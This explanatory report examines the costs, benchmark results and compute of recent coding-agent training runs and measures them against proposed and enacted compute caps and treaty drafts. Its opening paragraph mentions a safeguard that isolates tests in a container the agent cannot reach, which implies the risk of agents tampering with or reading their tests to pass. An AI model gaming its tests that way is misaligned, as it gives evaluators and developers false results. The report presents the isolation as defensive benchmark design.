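Terminal-Bench 2.1 no longer separates the best models well, so its developers released version 3.0, a harder set of 74 tasks, in July 2026. At launch, they reported scores of 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 33.8% for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 later reached 42.7% in mini-SWE-agent, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 3.0*. The new version runs its tests in a separate container that the agent can't access, and Prime Intellect plans the same protection for its training tasks.

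Version 4.0 followed in August. According to Terminal-Bench, it removes eight tasks, repairs others and gives agents eight hours for each of the remaining 66. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% in Codex. Better models explain only part of the rise since version 3.0, because Claude Fable 5 also went from 34.1% to 44.5% in the same harness, probably due to the new time limits and repairs.

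GLM-5.2 scores 67.8% on version 2.1 but only 5.1% on version 3.0, so a small model that scores 29.6% on version 2.1 would probably solve almost nothing on version 3.0. Testing is also expensive. Evaluating Claude Opus 5.5 on version 4.0 cost about $4,700, as much as the GPU time for a typical TMax run.

### SERA's recordings without tests

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of TMax's cost and nearly all of its complexity. In January 2026, another Ai2 team, which had 32 GPUs, tried to do without it. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent purely by imitation, without running tests to decide which recordings were good enough to imitate.

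Their method makes recordings from any code repository in four steps:

1. A teacher model receives the name of a randomly chosen function and a vague hint that it has a certain kind of bug. There may be no such bug. The teacher looks around, finds something to improve and changes it.
2. The teacher writes a description of its change in the style of a pull request.
3. In a fresh attempt, the teacher sees only the description and tries to make the same change.
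4. A program compares the two changes line by line.

The comparison gives a number between 0 and 1:

recall = lines of the first change that reappear in the second ÷ lines in the first change

If the first change has ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, the recall is 0.6. Shen and colleagues trained models on up to 7,400 recordings at several recall thresholds. Recordings that had passed no check worked about as well as perfect matches, although the team had expected that a stricter threshold might produce better training data.

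Shen and colleagues' explanation is that even a wrong fix shows a student model how to navigate a project and turn a request into an edit. The evidence that the thresholds perform equally well is limited, though, because they evaluated each setting with only three random seeds (repeats with different random choices), and the test for a difference between thresholds narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.066). They also suspect that correct code becomes more important once a model has learned the basics.

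The student needs the teacher's reasoning. When the team removed it from 4,200 recordings and kept only the commands, the student's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 41.0% to 23.0%.

### What $2,000 buys

Shen and colleagues report how the score rises with spending when the teacher is GLM-4.5-Air and a GPU-hour costs $2.

| Recordings | SWE-bench Verified | Cost of recordings and training |
|---|---|---|
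| None | 24.4% | – |
| 400 | 33.5% | $75 |
| 1,500 | 38.9% | $280 |
| 7,400 | 44.0% | $1,382 |
| 16,000 | 46.6% | $2,987 |

The first $75 spent adds nine points, while the last $1,600 adds fewer than three, so a developer with very little money can get a large part of the benefit.

SERA's best-known figure, about $2,000 or 40 GPU-days, is the cost of matching DeepSWE, according to the detailed accounts. DeepSWE is an earlier model that scored 42.2% after 9,180 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. SERA's best model scored 49.5% with a 32,000-token context and 54.2% with a 64,000-token context. It learned from about 25,000 recordings of the larger teacher model, GLM-4.6. At the per-recording cost in the table, SERA's best model would have cost $4,700, but using the larger teacher probably raised the cost.

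The comparison with reinforcement learning also omits the cost of training the teacher. DeepSWE had to discover its solutions, whereas SERA copied them from GLM-4.6, which Zhipu AI had paid to train. This hardly matters to a small developer, since GLM-4.6 is free to download. But GLM-4.6 itself scores 60.8% with the shorter history, and SERA gives little reason to expect a student to go far beyond its teacher.

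Reinforcement learning on repository tasks now takes less compute than it did for DeepSWE. Prime Intellect used 2,304 GPU-hours over two days to train GLM-4.5-Air, SERA's usual teacher, on Scale-SWE. The company's chart marks test scores of 39.8%, 55.4% and 52.2%, which appear to be the lowest, highest and final scores over about 1,000 steps. If so, the model gained almost 16 points, then lost about three. Shen and colleagues measured 57.4% for the same model on SWE-bench Verified with no extra training. If Prime Intellect used that benchmark too, most of the gain may have come from adapting to a new harness.

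### Whether coding agents still need environments

SERA trains agents without tests but still needs sandboxes. The teacher works in a container with the project installed, where it can run the code and see the errors. Shen and colleagues took 121 of their containers from SWE-smith, and they still needed SWE-bench's tests to check whether the student had improved. Developers don't have to collect or write tests for every training task, so they can use the method on private code that has few tests.

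The team tested this idea on three large public projects, using 8,000 recordings from each at about $1,300 per project. The specialized student slightly beat its teacher on Django and SymPy but lost on Sphinx. With the longer history, the teacher won on all three. The base model had probably seen all three projects in pretraining, so the benefit for private code is still unknown.

Line-by-line recall, which measures how much an agent's patch overlaps with the reference solution, can't easily replace tests in reinforcement learning. It is useful for comparing agents, because across 1,036 evaluations the agents with higher recall also passed more tests. But as a reward for a single attempt, it would penalize any correct fix written differently from the reference, such as Claude 2's repair of Matplotlib. Developers who want to train agents by more than imitation still need verifiers that run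 the code.

Recordings also go out of date faster than environments. Ivison and colleagues combined 47,000 of SERA's recordings with about 280,000 from other projects and trained two models on them. In an early version of their harness, the older Qwen3 8B improved from 7.3% to 16.4% on Terminal-Bench Lite, but the newer Qwen3.5 9B fell from 41.9% to 31.3%. The newer model was probably already better than some of the models that produced the recordings. Reinforcement learning on TMax's tasks improved both models, because each learned from its own attempts.

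## The training runs measured against proposed compute caps

Laws and treaty drafts measure training in FLOP, while developers mostly report chips, hours and dollars. Converting these figures to FLOP shows which published runs a compute cap would have stopped. The result also depends on what the cap counts, because training an agent uses a base model, thousands of rollouts and often a stronger model's output.

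### Thresholds that trigger duties

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, but it doesn't forbid training runs of any size. The developer of such a model has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). According to the Act's preamble, the total includes compute used for pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Rollouts probably count too, although the preamble doesn't name them.

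Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer who modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the developer can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Like the EU's threshold, it triggers duties rather than a ban. Ansari notes that the compute rules in the EU and the US have relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent way to check them.

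### Caps that would forbid training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty with three limits:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer has to report a run in advance, hand over the code and data for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
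- Above 10²³ FLOP, post-training is forbidden.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The draft has a separate post-training limit because of models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People have already downloaded many of them, and Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop their use. They think it is feasible to prevent large modifications, so the draft treats any further training of these models as post-training and doesn't count the compute used to train the base model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements, and only MIRI's has a strict post-training limit in FLOP.

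*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, gives a much higher example cap of 10²⁷ FLOP but counts more compute toward it. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train its base model, fine-tune it and prepare the data. A distilled model's total also includes the training of any larger model that supplied its synthetic data. Trial models that the developer discards don't count. Aguirre adds a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

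| Text | Limit in FLOP | Effect | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Base model | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties | Count | Counts, with a separate rule for modifiers | Not named, but synthetic data counts |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties | Count | Counts | Not named |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | Ban | Count | Doesn't count toward the post-training limit | Not named |
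| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | Ban | Count | Counts | Not named, but data preparation counts |

A treaty meant to limit agent training would have to specify whether rollouts count toward the compute cap. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, and they name reinforcement learning as an example. On a broad reading, rollouts count because reinforcement learning can't work without them. On a narrow reading, only the calculations that update the parameters count. Rollouts occupied 73% of the chips during INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning and 75% during TMax's, so the narrow reading would cut the total to about a quarter.

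### From chips and hours to FLOP

The usual conversion is:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit format that MIRI's draft uses as its standard, and an H200 is about as fast. Utilization is the share of that speed that the chips reach on average, here assumed to be 30%. For the two-day run in which Prime Intellect trained GLM-4.5-Air on Scale-SWE, this gives:

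48 chips × 172,800 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

One GPU-hour is therefore about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. TMax's 1,536 to 3,072 GPU-hours come to between 1.7 and 3.3 × 10²¹.

TMax's published settings also allow a second estimate, based on tokens. A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and another 6 to learn from it, or 8 in total. Ivison and colleagues ran 500 steps with eight tasks each and 32 rollouts per task, and a rollout could contain at most 65,536 tokens:

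500 × 8 × 32 = 128,000 rollouts

128,000 × 65,536 ≈ 8.4 × 10⁹ tokens

8.4 × 10⁹ tokens × 9 × 10⁹ parameters × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Generating the groups in which every rollout failed adds about 1 × 10²⁰, for a total of 7 × 10²⁰. The total leaves out groups that the model always solved and the extra computation for relating each token to earlier ones, but it assumes that every rollout reached the maximum length, so the true figure is probably lower.

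The token estimate is between a fifth and a half of the chip-hour estimate because the chips ran below full speed most of the time. Chips wait for sandboxes and slow rollouts, and when a model writes one token at a time, they spend much of their time moving parameters in and out of memory. The token count implies average utilization of roughly 7% to 13%, well below the 30% assumed in the chip-hour estimate.

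Chip-hours would be easier for regulators to check. Cloud companies already record them for billing, according to Ansari, whereas counters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. But a rule that converts chip-hours at a fixed rate would overstate the compute used in agent training relative to pretraining, because pretraining keeps chips busier.

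### The four runs in one table

| | SERA | TMax | Two-day run | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3.5 9B | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.5-Air-Base |
| Source of tasks or recordings | GLM-4.5-Air made the recordings | Gemini 3 Pro wrote the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol repaired them | GitHub changes that AI agents turned into tasks | Public collections, with DeepSeek-R1's answers for imitation |
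| GPU-hours | 960 | 1,536–3,072 | 2,304 | Up to 737,280 |
| FLOP at 30% utilization | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1.7–3.3 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | Up to 8 × 10²³ |
| Cost of chips | $1,920 | $3,100–$6,100 | $5,800–$13,800 | $1.8–$3.2 million |
| Result | About 42% on SWE-bench Verified, from 24% | 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 20.5% | About 52% on a coding test, apparently from 40% | Strong reasoning, but 9.1% on Terminal-Bench Hard |

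The SERA, TMax and two-day runs are 3 to 10 times below the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval, and 30 to 100 times below its post-training limit. They are also at least 10 times below the EU's lowest threshold for modified models.

The INTELLECT-3 project would have needed approval, because its first round of imitation alone took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. That round used 217 billion tokens, and the model uses 12 billion parameters for each token, at 6 FLOP per parameter. The project may also have exceeded the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. If its 512 chips ran for the full two months at 30% utilization, it used about eight times that limit. Staying within the limit would have meant an average utilization below 4%, which is low even for reinforcement learning, but the chips may not have run the whole time.

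The draft's hardware rule would affect all four projects. It requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. TMax used 64 chips, the two-day run used 48, and the SERA team had 32. These developers could have trained without approval, but clusters of that size would have had to be in monitored buildings.

A project also needs more compute than its final run uses. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large searches for good settings if they update a model's parameters. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on 13 tasksets. If each run took as long as the main one, the comparison used between 2 and 4 × 10²² FLOP. The treaty would require approval if the comparison counted as one search, but not if it counted as 13 separate runs. *Keep the Future Human* would not count the models that the team discarded.

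### The case that a cap leaves agent training alone

Some critics doubt that compute caps can control AI when people can download strong models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites an argument that efficient open-weight models make controls on large computing centers partly obsolete. Applied to agents, the case has three premises:

1. Anyone can copy the environments without using compute.
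2. Useful training runs are small enough to fit under the caps.
3. Strong base models are already free to download.

If all three hold, a cap on training compute doesn't stop agent training.

Developers can copy the environments, although many public tasks fail validation. Developers also need sandboxes, and Ivison and colleagues warn that running many of them is still so expensive or difficult that academic groups might not be able to do this training. A FLOP cap doesn't change those limits of money and skill.

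A more serious objection is that much of the public material comes from models that a small developer couldn't have trained. The table shows this for SERA, TMax and INTELLECT-3. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives another example, in which NVIDIA collected 490,000 command-line tasks and had DeepSeek-V3.2 produce the solutions. A cap wouldn't remove the existing tasks and recordings, or the open-weight models that made some of them. But it could stop the supply of stronger teacher models, and Shen and colleagues expect a model trained to imitate a teacher to improve only slightly on it.

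TMax offers some evidence that developers don't need a stronger model to write training tasks. When Qwen3.5 9B wrote its own, its score rose almost as much as with Gemini's tasks. Ivison and colleagues suggest that setting a problem can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku. But they don't know whether weaker or stronger models would behave the same way, and they expect their method to struggle with tasks that involve large existing codebases. Qwen3.5 9B had also already been pretrained by a large company.

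The claim that useful runs are small holds for the three runs in the table that used the least compute, if "useful" means a clear gain on one kind of work. The compute needed to train a coding agent has also fallen quickly. DeepSWE took 9,180 GPU-hours, or about 10²² FLOP, which is right at MIRI's approval level. SkyRL, another coding agent trained with reinforcement learning, took 4,601 GPU-hours to reach 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified. SERA matched DeepSWE with 960 GPU-hours.

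Further gains get expensive. Shen and colleagues fitted a curve to SERA's results:

score = c − a × cost⁻ᵇ

Here c is the highest score the method could approach, a sets how far below it the curve starts, and b sets how quickly the benefit of extra spending shrinks. The curve predicts that SERA would need $19,000 to match GLM-4.5-Air, the teacher model it imitates. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is 9,500 GPU-hours, or about 10²² FLOP. Matching a mid-sized open-weight teacher this way could therefore already require approval under MIRI's draft. The prediction is only a rough guide, because the measured costs end at about $3,000.

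The premise about base models has the strongest support. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash performed about as well as the best closed models on several agent tests when it was released in September 2026, and anyone can download it. If a cap on pretraining took effect today, developers could still start from a strong agent.

The small runs in the table all used models much smaller than the leading open-weight ones, but runs on larger models can also fit under the post-training limit. When Prime Intellect trained the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 on 28 machines, each step took under five minutes. At 30% utilization, that is at most 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step. A 500-step run, the same length as TMax's, would take about 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the post-training limit. For a run like this, cost and engineering would limit a small developer long before the cap did.

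However, a strong base model may gain little from a small run. TMax's recipe barely changed the score of Qwen3.6 27B, which was already well ahead of the trained 9-billion-parameter model. Most of these agents' ability comes from the original developer's training of the base model. A developer under a compute cap can therefore easily start from a good agent, but will find it hard to improve it much.

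The three premises support the conclusion that a cap would leave small-scale agent training legal, but they don't show that small runs can produce agents as good as the best ones.

### Counting everything that went into a model

One response is to count the compute used to train the base model and the teacher, as *Keep the Future Human* does. INTELLECT-3, for example, learned from DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the figures that Scher and colleagues use. Adding INTELLECT-3's own post-training of up to 8 × 10²³ FLOP brings the total to about 5 × 10²⁴, before counting the base model. That is six times the post-training alone, but only about 0.5% of Aguirre's cap.

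OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If a cap were as low as 10²⁴ FLOP and counted the base model's training compute, even an hour of fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120B would be illegal. A government would then have to police thousands of tiny runs. MIRI's draft avoids this by giving post-training its own limit.

Cumulative counting also requires figures that outsiders may not have. The total for TMax might have to include the training of Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which repaired them. *Keep the Future Human* counts a larger model toward a distilled model's total if the larger one provides "synthetic data or other training input". TMax's model learned from its own attempts and didn't copy Gemini's answers, so whether it counts as distilled is unclear. This question matters more with public environments, because thousands of developers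 may train on tasks that the same model wrote.

High caps are also weak because a finished model can do more when it runs with more computation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari argues that an ability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training may need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or attempts a problem many times. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is far below Aguirre's training cap and both of the thresholds that trigger duties. Aguirre adds a separate limit on the computation used to run models, which the EU's threshold does not cover.

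### Lower limits on post-training

Lawmakers could instead lower the post-training limit enough to prohibit runs like TMax. A limit of 10²¹ FLOP would prohibit all or nearly all of the runs in the table if compute is estimated from chip-hours, but it would still allow TMax if compute is estimated from tokens.

Enforcement would be harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten divide it into keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls. Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, and TMax used only 64 chips. Epoch AI searched public sources, concentrating on large sites, and located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips.

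Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of under 100 chips could be quite difficult to find, while clusters of 100,000 would be easy, and they expect even their 16-chip rule to be a challenge. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They set the approval level high enough that hobbyists wouldn't exceed it by accident, and they think smaller runs probably pose little risk, so on this view leaving runs like TMax unsupervised is a deliberate compromise.

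Agent training also makes monitoring harder. Inspectors under MIRI's draft would start by checking whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one, but reinforcement learning mixes the two, with about three quarters of the chips running the model. A treaty could deal with this by having inspectors assess a whole cluster instead of individual machines.

### Controls on weights and research

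Restrictions on releasing model weights would target what small developers can least afford to make themselves. They could keep future models from being released but couldn't recall those already downloaded. Because open-weight models keep improving, a rule adopted in 2027 would leave much stronger models in circulation than one adopted in 2025.

Such rules would also restrict small developers more than large ones. A company with its own private base model could keep training it, within whatever limits applied, while projects like SERA and TMax would have to keep using old models. Governments would have to apply the restrictions internationally, since Chinese companies made the base models for all four runs in the table.

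MIRI's draft also restricts research. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes data generation, reinforcement-learning algorithms and post-training. Publishing a better training recipe or a new way of generating environments might therefore be illegal even if the experiments used very little compute. The definition leaves out methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. So developers could probably still improve harnesses, which raised the score of Orchard's assistant by 14 points without further training.

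Scher and colleagues justify the research limits with an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²³ FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP today, which is slightly more than INTELLECT-3's maximum. The estimate comes from past progress in language models and may not hold for agent training, but SERA's result suggests that costs in agent training can fall at least as fast.

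*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting regulators revise a compute threshold quickly, so they could lower it whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less compute. This would adjust the cap for better algorithms and environments. But each reduction would make violations harder to detect, the trade-off Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

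### What a large run still adds

Defenders of caps can also accept that small runs will continue and argue that large ones matter more. DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1,200 to 4,000 times as much as each small run in the table. The best closed models score about three times as high on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as TMax's 9-billion-parameter model.

The steadily rising scores of INTELLECT-3 and DeepSeek's model suggest that post-training also benefits from scale. Xiaomi trained its coding specialist in about 120,000 environments, while a run like TMax's uses roughly 7,000 tasks. A limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow dozens of TMax-sized runs, but probably not the longest runs at the largest companies.

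This defense is limited because AI also improves through better algorithms. Scher and colleagues warn that restricting only compute or only algorithms would let progress continue through the other, and small developers can eventually use many of the better algorithms too. But finding better algorithms also takes compute, as the TMax team's collapsed runs show on a small scale.
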